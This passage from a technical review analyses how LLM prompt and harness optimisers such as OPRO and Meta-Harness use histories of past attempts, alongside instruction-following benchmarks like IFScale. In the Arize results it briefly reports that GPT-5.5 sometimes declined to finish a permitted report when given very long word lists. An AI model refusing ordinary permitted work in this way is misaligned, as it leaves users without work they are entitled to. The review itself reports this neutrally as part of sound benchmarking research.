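In the best-known test with longer lists, the score is the share of instructions followed. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, had 20 models write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues call the test IFScale and distinguish three patterns of decline, which Kutomanov summarises with these examples:

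| Pattern | What happens as words are added | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score stays almost perfect up to some number, then falls quickly and becomes unstable | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Linear | The score falls at a steady rate | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Exponential | The score falls quickly at first, then more slowly | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout |

When lists had 150 to 200 words, models omitted words near the end noticeably more often than words near the beginning, but when the lists were longest, they omitted words from all parts about equally.

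These limits are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 post by a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeats the test. Three of the original models produced curves with the same shapes as before, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with its threshold. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.
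- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, then often used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 included about 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Beyond that it did worse, and it sometimes declined to finish the report.

There were few runs, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total. The post's claim that models have become ten times better at following instructions is also too general. GPT-5.5 could include thousands of words, but fewer than half of its answers to seven of Vasileva's rules were perfect.

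Part of the contrast comes from scoring, since a report with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 and would not count as perfect. The kind of rule also matters. A model can insert required words one at a time, but adding a sentence to satisfy one rule can break another about the number of sentences. In Vasileva's tests, models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but only 40% of the time on average over all list lengths. For required words, the figures were 98% and 80%.

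### Does the threshold survive a change of scoring?

The threshold pattern in IFScale is a real feature of performance on this test. Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions can't explain it. With 500 required words, each missing word lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so the score collapses only if the model omits many words. The pattern also doesn't seem to be an accident of the original runs, since Arize found it again in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

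A sharp bend in the accuracy curve could arise without any sudden change in how well a model keeps track of the list. Suppose a model can fit up to 300 required words into a report. It scores 100% with 300 words on the list, 75% with 400 and 60% with 500. The curve bends sharply at 300 because longer lists exceed this fixed limit. A reasoning model that checks its draft against the list could show the same pattern if it has room to check only a limited number of words.

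Another possibility, suggested by the instability beyond the threshold, is that some answers fail as a whole. If a model included each of 500 words with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, its scores would typically vary by about two points from one report to the next. If it wrote a perfect report 70% of the time and none at all otherwise, its average would be the same, but each score would be either 100% or zero. The newer models in Arize's test fail this way when they refuse or run out of room. A threshold in the average could therefore mark the point where whole answers start to fail, even if the model can still keep track of every word.

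Publishing every report's score, rather than averages over a few runs, would help distinguish between these explanations. Counting refusals and unfinished reports separately would show whether the share of included words also falls sharply in finished reports. A sharp fall there would be better evidence of a limit on tracking.

### Obeying instructions and reading them

The multiplication argument doesn't apply to an optimiser's 1,600 past instructions, because the optimiser reads them as data rather than following them. It can overlook one and still write a valid new instruction, whereas an essay that breaks one of its 80 rules is imperfect. The optimiser also doesn't have to fit 1,600 items into its answer, so it won't run out of room for them.

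Both tasks require the model to keep track of many items, and part of the difficulty of obeying rules is finding them. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which up to six rules accumulate over a 20-turn conversation. When all the rules were repeated at the end, the share of rules that models obeyed rose by 22.3 points on average. An optimiser could have similar trouble finding the relevant records in a long history.

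Models also struggle with long lists they only have to read. In an experiment by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov summarises, models read a stream of updates to the values of several named items and had to give the latest value of each. With text length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two items and less than 5% right with 46. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on many cases at once, using tasks they do well one case at a time. Performance fell slightly up to about 20 to 100 cases, then collapsed. The number of cases had a stronger effect than prompt length.

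These results are closer to an optimiser's situation than the tests of obedience are, but they may still overstate the problem. Finding a pattern in past scores doesn't require perfect recall of each one. Suppose half of the 1,600 instructions tell the model to check its answer and average 84%, while the other half don't and average 80%. If the optimiser puts 5% of each half in the wrong group, the measured difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.6, which still shows which kind works better. Overlooking records would matter much more if only three of the 1,600 contained the useful idea.

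The limits on following many instructions at once apply more directly to the prompts the optimiser writes, because a new prompt's score depends on how well the second model follows it. If an optimiser with a long history turned every lesson into a rule and wrote a prompt with 80 rules, the second model would probably break some of them. Better use of the history could then raise the score little or not at all, unless the optimiser also learned which rules to leave out.

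## Optimisers shown a list of past instructions and scores

Yang and colleagues call their method OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). Its optimiser gets information about earlier attempts only from a list in its prompt, so the effect of a longer list should be easy to measure. Yang and colleagues did not measure it, and later work has measured it only in part.

### One step of OPRO

On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, each step works as follows.

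1. The program lists the best 20 instructions in the optimiser's prompt, called the meta-prompt, from the lowest score to the highest. It rounds the scores to whole numbers.
2. It adds three solved problems, picked at random from the training set, with a marker showing where the new instruction will go.
3. It sends this prompt to the optimiser eight times. The sampling temperature is 1.0, so the eight proposals usually differ.
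4. The second model, called the scorer, tries each proposal on about 260 training problems, the same ones throughout the run.
5. The program adds the eight proposals to the history and picks the best 20 again.

After 200 steps, the researchers test the resulting instructions on 1,319 new problems. The list contains only each instruction's wording and score, so the optimiser has to infer why one instruction might score ten points higher than another.

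### A run from 60.5% to 80.2%

In one run, the optimiser was an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2-L and the scorer was the untuned version. These are some of the instructions it found, with the largest number of proposals the optimiser could have written by then:

| Step | Instruction | Score | Proposals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5% | 0 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2% | 16 |
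| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3% | 32 |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9% | 40 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2% | 48 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% | 856 |

The first 48 proposals brought a gain of 17.7 points, and the next 808 brought two. (Yang and colleagues also give 80.2% as the last instruction's result on the test problems, where "Let's do the math!" got 76.3%, so the later gain may be closer to four points.)

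The paper plots the average score of the eight proposals in each step, which rises in leaps. According to Yang and colleagues, a leap often comes several steps after the optimiser first found a much better instruction. In the meantime it writes similar instructions, which gradually push the worse ones out of the top 20 shown in the prompt. Once the prompt holds only good instructions, all eight new proposals tend to be good.

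Suppose the list holds 20 instructions that score around 62%, and a new one that scores 78% replaces one of them. If three of the eight instructions proposed in each later step resemble the new one and score in the 70s, replacing the other 19 takes seven steps. The list's average score rises during those steps, even though the optimiser found the better instruction before they began.

Such a leap differs from one caused by a longer history. If every proposal is usable, the prompt holds one past instruction at step 1, nine at step 2, 17 at step 3 and 20 from step 4 onwards. Later leaps happened while the number of entries stayed at 20, so they must have come from better entries or luck. To find a leap caused by length, an experimenter would have to give the same optimiser short and long lists drawn from the same run.

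### What the ablations varied

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system to see how much that part matters. Yang and colleagues ran their ablations on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench task that involves judging whether statements about sports are plausible, with three runs per setting.

| Part varied | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of past instructions | Worst first, best first, random | Worst first improved faster and ended higher |
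| Scores | Whole numbers, 20 bands, hidden | Showing scores helped |
| Solved problems in the prompt | 0, 3, 10 | Some were essential, but 10 were not necessarily better than 3 |
| Proposals per step, with the same total | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 did best overall |
| Sampling temperature | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.0 did best |

None of these ablations varies the number of past instructions. The limit of 20 was set to fit the context length, so there is no reason to think it is the best number.

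The effect of order suggests that the optimiser gives some entries more weight than others, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the entries nearest the end of the prompt influence it most. If so, putting 1,580 weaker instructions above the best 20 might change little. They also suggest that ten solved problems can distract the optimiser from the list of instructions. A very long list could also distract it from the solved problems.

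Two other comparisons show that some history is better than almost none. When the optimiser wrote 50 instructions at once, having seen only the starting instruction and its score, none beat the starting instruction on GSM8K. The step-by-step method found "Let's do the math!" with about the same number of proposals. Yang and colleagues also tested EvoPrompt, a rival method in which the optimiser combines two past prompts at a time. On GSM8K, EvoPrompt made the instructions worse. They think this is mainly because its prompt contains no solved problems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of showing two past instructions instead of 20.

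The appendix contains one remark in favour of a longer list. It concerns a separate experiment in which the optimiser had to find the two numbers, w and b, that minimised a formula. The optimiser often got stuck when every pair in the prompt had the same wrong w or the same wrong b. Yang and colleagues write that getting stuck is less likely when the prompt includes more past solutions, but they give no figures. This is plausible because a longer list is more likely to contain a pair with a different w or b, though one well-chosen extra pair might help as much as many.

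### Optimisers that make poor use of the list

A longer list can't help much if the optimiser barely benefits from a short one. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with weaker models, using each as both optimiser and scorer. They kept the best 20 instructions in the prompt and ran 100 steps. The table compares the best instruction found with a standard human-written one, "Let's think step by step".

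| Model | Standard instruction | Best from OPRO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

For three of the five models, none of the proposals, which numbered up to 800, was as good as the standard instruction. The winning instruction for two of the Llama models was "The correlation is present", which is unrelated to school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimise their own prompts. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Llama model gained and the largest lost the most. Each model also did the scoring, so a weak result could come from a poor optimiser or from a scorer that responds erratically to wording.

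These models are now old, but they differed widely as optimisers. Yang and colleagues also had three of them search for the shortest route through 50 points, giving each the same kind of list of past routes and their lengths. GPT-4's routes ended up 11% longer than the shortest possible, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 133% longer, and those of text-bison, a Google model, 220% longer.

### With and without a history

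*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a history helps. Nine models tried to improve programs for 20 machine learning competitions, once with a record of their earlier solutions and once without. Each entry in the record held program code, results and an analysis, so it was much longer than a one-line instruction. The table shows six of the models. The ratio is the result with history divided by the result without, averaged over the 20 tasks, so a value above 1 favours history.

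| Model | Tasks won with history, 10 steps | 20 steps | Ratio, 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 18 | 1.28 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 14 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 14 | 1.08 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 13 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 11 | 1.93 | 1.18 | 1.03 |

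History helped all nine models on most of the tasks. Between 10 and 20 steps, the ratio rose for five models and fell for four (the three at the bottom of the table and Grok-3). Li and colleagues take the decline in Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that some models use long contexts poorly.

The figures support a different reading at least as well. With history, DeepSeek-R1 kept improving, and its solutions went from 1.19 times as good as the starting solution at 10 steps to 1.22 times at 20, so it is more likely that the version without history caught up.

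The average ratios are also easily skewed. At 10 steps with history, Gemini's solutions averaged 1.19 times the quality of the starting solution but 2.08 times that of the version without history. This is possible only if the version without history finished below the starting solution on some tasks. One such failure can dominate the average. For example, 19 ratios of 1 and one ratio of 22 average 2.05. The number of tasks won is less sensitive to such failures, and between 10 and 20 steps it changed by more than one only for GPT-4o.

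Li and colleagues also used ten classic puzzles, such as finding a short route or colouring a network with few colours. GPT-4o did better without history on six of the ten puzzles after 5 steps, seven after 10 and eight after 20. Ten puzzles are too few to rule out chance, but the results contrast sharply with those in machine learning, where GPT-4o did better with history in 18 of 20 cases. Li and colleagues found that models often responded to an error by writing a completely new solution instead of repairing the old one.

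The history gets longer as the number of steps increases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer history from that of more chances to improve. It shows that having a history usually helps, at least in machine learning, but not how the benefit depends on the history's length.

### The whole history against a selection

*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. Its system chooses one of eight machine learning algorithms and adjusts that algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns, trying 300 combinations per dataset. The language model GPT-4o-mini proposes about a third of these, and Bayesian optimisation proposes the rest. Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method that fits a curve to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial.

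They ran the system on ten datasets with six versions of the language model's history, all limited to the algorithm in question, and ranked the results.

| Past trials shown to the language model | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Selected trials plus the path to the current settings | 1.80 |
| Selected trials only | 2.30 |
| Best 20 | 2.80 |
| All | 3.60 |
| Path to the current settings only | 4.30 |
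| None | 5.40 |

The selection keeps a trial unless another trial started from settings closer to the current ones and also scored higher. The path is the series of changes that led to the current settings.

Showing the optimiser its full history worked better than showing it nothing but worse than showing it only the best 20 trials. Since the full history includes those 20, a lack of information can't explain the worse result. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the many mediocre or redundant trials, which dilute the useful ones. They suggest that seeing the sequence of trials helps by revealing trends and by discouraging a return to settings that have already failed.

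This is evidence that a longer list doesn't help much, but it has limits. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, which may be small. The "full" history was also fairly short, since the system in the main experiment used an average of 43% of its trials, or about 130 out of 300, on the best algorithm. And GPT-4o-mini is a cheap model from 2024, so a stronger one might handle a long history better.

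Another of their experiments suggests that the accumulated scores held information the language model wasn't using. When the model made all the proposals, the system led for the first 70 or so trials, but after about 110 a version that used only Bayesian optimisation was ahead. The language model started with useful general knowledge about settings, but the statistical method made better use of the growing record. So, at least for numerical settings, the fifth premise (that the added history holds new information) seems better supported than the fourth (that the optimiser can use it).

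### When most of the gain comes in round one

A history can also add little because the model's first proposal is already close to its best. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026), which is independent of *OPT-BENCH*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve classification rules for breast cancer and the settings of three machine learning systems. It ran each of the four tasks three times, and the first round brought most of the gain in all of them. When the model tuned the training of a small language model, for example, the first round raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.3 to 0.5, after which progress stopped.

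Li attributes this to what the model learned in training. In another task, two of the three runs independently arrived at the same 16 settings, which suggests that the model was drawing on familiar advice. On such problems, a history of past attempts may add little. But the runs stopped after two consecutive rounds without progress, and many lasted only three to five rounds, so we can't tell from them what effect a few hundred past attempts would have had.

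Li also tested a simplified version of OPRO, which showed the model the ten best past settings and their scores. On a task of predicting income, this version scored 0.9303 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An agent that could also read the results of each training run scored 0.9314. Li credits the difference to the agent's ability to diagnose problems, because all three runs of the OPRO version largely ignored an imbalance in the data. The observation about the imbalance is useful, but the gap in scores is too small to show that the agent did better, since Li says that differences below about 0.005 are indistinguishable with three runs.

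### Why more entries may add little

In principle, a longer list has a clear statistical advantage. Suppose that instructions asking the scorer to check its answer average 64%, and the rest average 60%. Other differences in wording move the scores by about 8 points in either direction. An optimiser that compared the two groups would estimate the four-point benefit with the following typical error:

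| History, half of it with the request to check | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 different instructions | 3.6 points |
| 1,600 different instructions | 0.4 points |
| 1,600 instructions in 40 families of near-copies | 2.5 points |

A four-point benefit that is barely visible with 20 instructions is obvious with 1,600 different ones. But if the 1,600 are 40 basic wordings with 40 trivial variants each, most of the advantage of the longer history disappears, because it holds only about 40 independent pieces of evidence. OPRO tends to produce such groups of near-duplicates because the optimiser writes instructions that resemble the best ones in its prompt.

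Small changes in wording can move scores by more than the 8 points in this example. With PaLM 2-L as the scorer, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% on GSM8K and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. When the effects of wording are this large and erratic, the list may contain few general lessons.

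Chance also affects the scores, so some instructions make the list partly by luck. On many BIG-Bench tasks, Yang and colleagues scored each instruction on only about 50 examples. If 1,600 instructions all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best 20 would score about 93% on average. The errors aren't fully independent in practice, because all the instructions were scored on the same examples, but scores were often 5 to 20 points higher during optimisation than on new examples.

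Imitation is another obstacle. In one run, the untuned PaLM 2-L was the optimiser and started with an empty instruction and "The answer is". It mostly wrote other sentence openings, such as "Here you go:" and "Let's do it:". "Let's do it:" scored 75.1%, so imitation can work well, but an optimiser shown 1,580 poor instructions may also produce more of them. Yang and colleagues noticed that weak entries could strongly affect the output, especially early in a run.

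Leaving out the failures also makes it harder to tell which features are associated with success. In the example above, about 16 of the best 20 out of 1,600 instructions would contain the request to check. The same could happen if the request made no difference and the optimiser had put it in 80% of everything it wrote. The discarded instructions would show whether the request was associated with higher scores. The scores within the top 20 aren't enough to show this, because the cut-off shrinks the lead of instructions with the request from four points to only 0.4.

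An optimiser that sees only successes may also propose an old failure again. The 49.4% instruction, for example, is a natural one to try after seeing the two better ones. Including the failures lets the optimiser avoid repeats, but doesn't ensure that it will. In the experiment with w and b, the optimisers sometimes proposed a pair that was already in the prompt, even while stating that it was new. They almost never did so when they first compared the new pair with all the old ones. This check takes far longer with 1,600 entries than with 20.

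### The cost of 2,000 entries

If an instruction and its score take 50 tokens, 20 entries take 1,000 tokens and 2,000 entries take 100,000. OPRO sends the prompt eight times per step, so the totals grow quickly:

| | 20 entries | 2,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| One step (8 prompts) | 8,000 tokens | 800,000 tokens |
| 200 steps | 1.6 million tokens | 160 million tokens |

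The last figure applies only if all 2,000 entries exist from the start, perhaps from earlier runs. A complete history that grows from nothing to 1,600 entries during the run would take about 64 million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues attribute OPRO's heavy use of tokens to scoring. Testing eight proposals on 260 problems each takes 2,080 attempts per step. At 300 tokens per attempt, that is about 620,000 tokens, whatever the length of the history. A hundredfold increase in the history, from 20 entries to 2,000, would therefore little more than double the total per step, from about 630,000 tokens to 1.4 million.

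## Optimisers given the full record of past attempts

Each entry in OPRO's list holds only a wording and a score, while other systems keep the whole record of each attempt. The clearest evidence that a model needs some minimum amount of that record comes from a small transformer trained on the learning histories of other programs.

### A threshold of about one episode

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to earn more of them, usually by changing its weights. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer that gets better at a task while its weights stay fixed.

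1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks. The researchers save every observation, action and reward, from the agent's first clumsy attempts to its last.
2. A transformer reads stretches of these histories and learns to predict the agent's next action, just as a language model learns to predict the next token.
3. The transformer acts on a new task with fixed weights. Its context holds the most recent steps of its own record.

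The agents in the histories improved over time, so the transformer predicts their actions best if it learns to choose actions slightly better than those in its context. When the context contains the transformer's own past attempts, it therefore improves on them.

One of the tasks, Dark Key-to-Door, takes place on a nine-by-nine grid where the agent can see only its own position. Finding an invisible key earns one point, and then finding an invisible door earns another. An episode lasts 50 steps, after which the agent restarts on a random square while the key and door stay in place. The key and door can be placed in 81² = 6,561 ways. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of these, yet the transformer became nearly optimal on placements that were mostly new to it.

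Laskin and colleagues then trained versions with different context sizes. The versions improved from one episode to the next only when the context was about as long as an episode or longer, and they needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. According to the paper's text, this test used Dark Room, a simpler task with 20-step episodes, but according to the caption it used Dark Key-to-Door. Both tasks give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring probably does not explain the threshold.

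The threshold makes sense because a short context drops earlier discoveries. Suppose the agent finds the key on step 10 of a 50-step episode. A 30-step context loses that discovery before the next episode begins. A 50-step context keeps it for the first ten steps of the next episode, and a 200-step context keeps it through the next three episodes.

A short context also limits what a transformer can learn in training. A 30-step excerpt almost never includes a later episode in which the agent does better, so the transformer can learn to imitate a level of skill but not to improve on it.

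The experiment trained a separate model for each context size, so it can't separate these two effects. It also doesn't show that a fixed model changes its behaviour when its context grows. To test that, an experimenter could take the model trained with a four-episode context and hide all but the last 30 steps of its record.

A long context alone isn't enough either. Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer with the same multi-episode context, but only on the actions of agents that had already mastered their tasks. In most settings it failed to improve with practice, because its training data contained no exploration. The number of training tasks mattered too. Versions trained on 1, 9 or 18 placements learned nothing on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

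Laskin and colleagues did hold the model fixed in one experiment. They filled its context with excerpts from another agent's history in Dark Room, taken from early and late in that agent's training. The transformer improved on every excerpt until it was nearly optimal, and did so faster when the excerpt showed better play. The content of the record therefore affects how quickly a fixed model improves, even when the length doesn't change.

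*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) indirectly supports the idea that the context must show progress. Zisman and colleagues made artificial learning histories by replacing a fixed policy's actions with random ones, then gradually reducing the share of random actions. Transformers trained on these histories also learned to improve. On a version of the key-and-door task, they did best when the simulated progress took 2,000 episodes, and worse when it took 4,000 or 10,000. A context of four episodes covers 0.2% of a 2,000-episode history but 0.04% of a 10,000-episode one, so slow progress is hard to see. Progress over just 200 episodes also gave worse results, which Zisman and colleagues attribute to too little exploration in the data.

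Twenty OPRO entries describe 20 finished attempts, far more than the two to four this transformer needed, so the threshold gives no reason to expect a second jump between 20 entries and 1,600. The threshold matters more when the record of a single attempt is too long for the context window, because an optimiser given only part of one attempt can't compare it with others.

### Ten million tokens from one attempt

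*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that is given records of this length and improves harnesses over repeated iterations. A harness is the code around a language model that determines what to store, retrieve and put in the prompt. The optimiser is Claude Code, a program in which a model (here Claude Opus 4.6) can run commands and edit files.

1. The optimiser looks through the files on earlier harnesses and writes one or more new ones.
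2. A separate program tests each new harness on a set of tasks, always with the same underlying model.
3. The program saves the harness's code, its scores and its execution traces in a new folder. A trace is a full log of a run, including prompts, commands and the model's outputs.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations.

Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier text optimisers received between 100 and 30,000 tokens of information per step, and that OPRO received about 2,000. In *Meta-Harness*, testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens. At 10 million each, the records of 20 harnesses would total 200 million tokens, and even GPT-6 Astra could take in less than 0.5% of them in one prompt.

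The optimiser therefore searches the folders and opens only the files it selects. Lee and colleagues counted the files it read during a ten-iteration search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. It read a median of 82 files per iteration, with a range of 69 to 99. About 41% were harness code, 40% traces and 6% scores.

An optimiser can thus have far more history available than it reads, and the 10 million tokens measure only what is available. The 82 files can't be converted into a token count, because a search command may return a single line of a file. Storing ten times as many records might give the optimiser more to choose from without filling more of its context. That avoids some of the problems of very long prompts but adds another, because the optimiser gets no help from records it never opens.

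This approach depends on the model's skill at searching files. Lee and colleagues think it became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. If an optimiser suddenly begins to benefit from a large archive, the cause may be a better model rather than a larger archive.

### Scores, summaries and full logs

To find out which part of the record matters, Lee and colleagues limited what the optimiser could see. The optimiser wrote harnesses that GPT-OSS-120B used to classify texts, for example sorting descriptions of symptoms by disease. The table also includes a method that used no history and wrote each harness independently from the same starting point. Accuracies are for the tasks used during the search.

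| What the optimiser could see | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median harness written with full traces was better than the best one written without them. Seeing only past code and scores brought almost no benefit over having no history, at least in this comparison. Unlike a score, a trace can show why a harness failed, for example because it retrieved the wrong examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that summaries may even do harm by removing useful details, but the evidence is thin. The medians with and without summaries are almost equal, and the 2.6-point gap between the best results could easily be luck.

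The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more history, because all three versions with a history could draw on every earlier harness. Full traces added both more text and a different kind of information, and either could have caused the improvement. A cleaner test would give the optimiser full traces from only the latest harness, then from the latest 5, 20 and 40. Another would keep all the attempts but limit how many tokens of each trace the optimiser could read.

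The speed of the improvement suggests that the kind of information mattered more than the number of attempts. With traces, the optimiser matched the final accuracy of two rival systems, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover, after four evaluations, when it had very few past attempts to learn from. It kept improving and finished more than ten points ahead. The later records may have helped too, but more attempts also mean more chances to find a good harness by luck.

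In the TerminalBench-2 search, the optimiser drew a new conclusion from a few detailed records. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The optimiser's first two candidates each combined a different bug fix with the same rewritten prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third iteration, the optimiser noted that the prompt was the common factor and tested the bug fixes without it, and the score rose to 63.3%. After three more failures, it produced the best harness of the search by leaving the existing code alone and adding a step that lists the installed software before the model starts work.

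Comparing the candidates required two failures with something in common, so one record would not have been enough. Two were enough, and nothing in the example suggests that hundreds would produce a further ability. The diagnosis may also be wrong. All four scores are multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 90 trials each. If so, the first two candidates lost only five or six successes, some perhaps by chance.

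### Reading fewer logs more closely

More traces don't guarantee a better harness. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared its own optimiser with *Meta-Harness* on GAIA2, a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone. On the tasks used for selecting harnesses, AutoSaddler reached 72.3% after learning from 147 traces, while *Meta-Harness* peaked at 61.5% with 1,400. On new tasks, AutoSaddler scored 62.0%, *Meta-Harness* 53.2% and the original harness 53.0%.

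The two systems differ in too many ways for this to show that fewer traces are better. AutoSaddler restricts the kinds of edits the optimiser can make, records lessons from each one, and checks promising edits on separate tasks. Without those checks and lessons, its score on new tasks fell to 50.6%, below that of the original harness. *Meta-Harness* may therefore have had plenty of information but no protection against changes that helped only on the tasks used during optimisation. Park and colleagues also adapted *Meta-Harness* to GAIA2 themselves, and its inventors might have got better results from it.

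A further experiment kept the traces but changed how the optimiser read them. In the full system, an agent searches the traces and the harness code for the cause of each failure. In the simpler version, a model reads the trace and the results once and states a likely reason. The simpler version scored 57.8% on new tasks, compared with 62.0% for the full system. But a repeat of the whole search with the full system scored 58.6%, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

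Raw records also worked better than tidied ones in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an optimiser that adapts harnesses to small, cheap models. The developers first converted the traces from JSON, a structured data format, into more readable text. The conversion sometimes removed details that explained a failure, and the optimiser did better with the raw files. This is a lesson from building the system, with no figures to support it, but it agrees with the comparison by Lee and colleagues. In both cases, the advantage came from more detail about the same attempts.

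The optimiser sees full traces only from the latest batch of tasks, along with summaries of its earlier edits and their effects. Without the summaries, it tended to rediscover similar fixes. The developers also found that, for the same budget, several independent searches worked better than one long search with a very long history, because the separate searches explored more varied designs.

Some of the resulting gains were very large. On a task of finding anomalies in sensor data, the small model Gemma 4 26B went from 5.0% to 99.4%. The new harness gave it a custom tool for querying the database, cut its other tools from more than 40 to a handful, and explained how the database named its tables. Ministral 3 8B, a weaker model, scored zero on the same task with either harness. Someone who saw only Gemma's scores might conclude that the model had acquired a new ability.

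### Drawing out abilities or adding new ones

A better harness can help a model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do (elicitation) or let it do tasks it could never do before (expansion). Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by running each model on the same tasks up to 128 times.

Their measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

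pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 16 successes in 64 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 69%. When k equals n, the average pass@k over all tasks is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. Elicitation mostly raises pass@1, and expansion also raises pass@k for large k.

Kim and colleagues optimised harnesses with *Meta-Harness*, this time using Claude Opus 5 to write them. They ran a smaller model with the original and optimised harnesses, and a larger model with the original harness. The table gives the results for three classification tasks, where the smaller model was GPT-OSS-20B and the larger was GPT-OSS-120B.

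| Task and number of attempts | Small model, original harness | Small model, optimised | Large model, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases from symptoms, 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Diseases from symptoms, 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Criminal charges from cases, 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Criminal charges from cases, 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| Ingredients of a chemical reaction, 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
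| Ingredients of a chemical reaction, 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

The pattern is clearest for criminal charges. With one attempt, the new harness put the small model 16 points ahead of the large one. That lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and with 64 the small model was four points behind. With the new harness, the small model solved 49 of the 53 cases (out of 100) that it had solved at least once with the old one, plus seven others. Those 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained in pass@1, so most of the improvement was elicitation of an ability the model already had.

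Even the seven new cases may not be expansion, because failing 64 attempts doesn't show that a model could never solve a case. A model that solves a case 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. Guessing also raises pass@k, but Kim and colleagues checked four tasks with fixed sets of labels and found that both harnesses beat random guessing at four and eight attempts.

Expansion is easier to see when the model can look things up. HotpotQA questions can require facts from more than one article. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, Qwen3-8B repeated the question as its second search query and never found the article it needed in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for a name from the first search's results, which found the article in 125 runs and led to the right answer in 122.

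The model and its harness could now answer a question they could not answer before. But Qwen3-8B answered correctly almost every time it had the article, so it already had the necessary reading ability. This counts as expansion only if one measures the model with its harness, rather than the model alone.

Optimised harnesses barely increased the number of hard HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B could solve. With 128 attempts, it solved 70.7% with the original harness and 70.7% to 73.2% with the optimised ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the original. None of the 40 harnesses from one search let Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B at any number of attempts. Focusing the search on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3% but left pass@128 at 73.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, in which case Qwen3-32B's lead at 128 attempts would be two or three questions.

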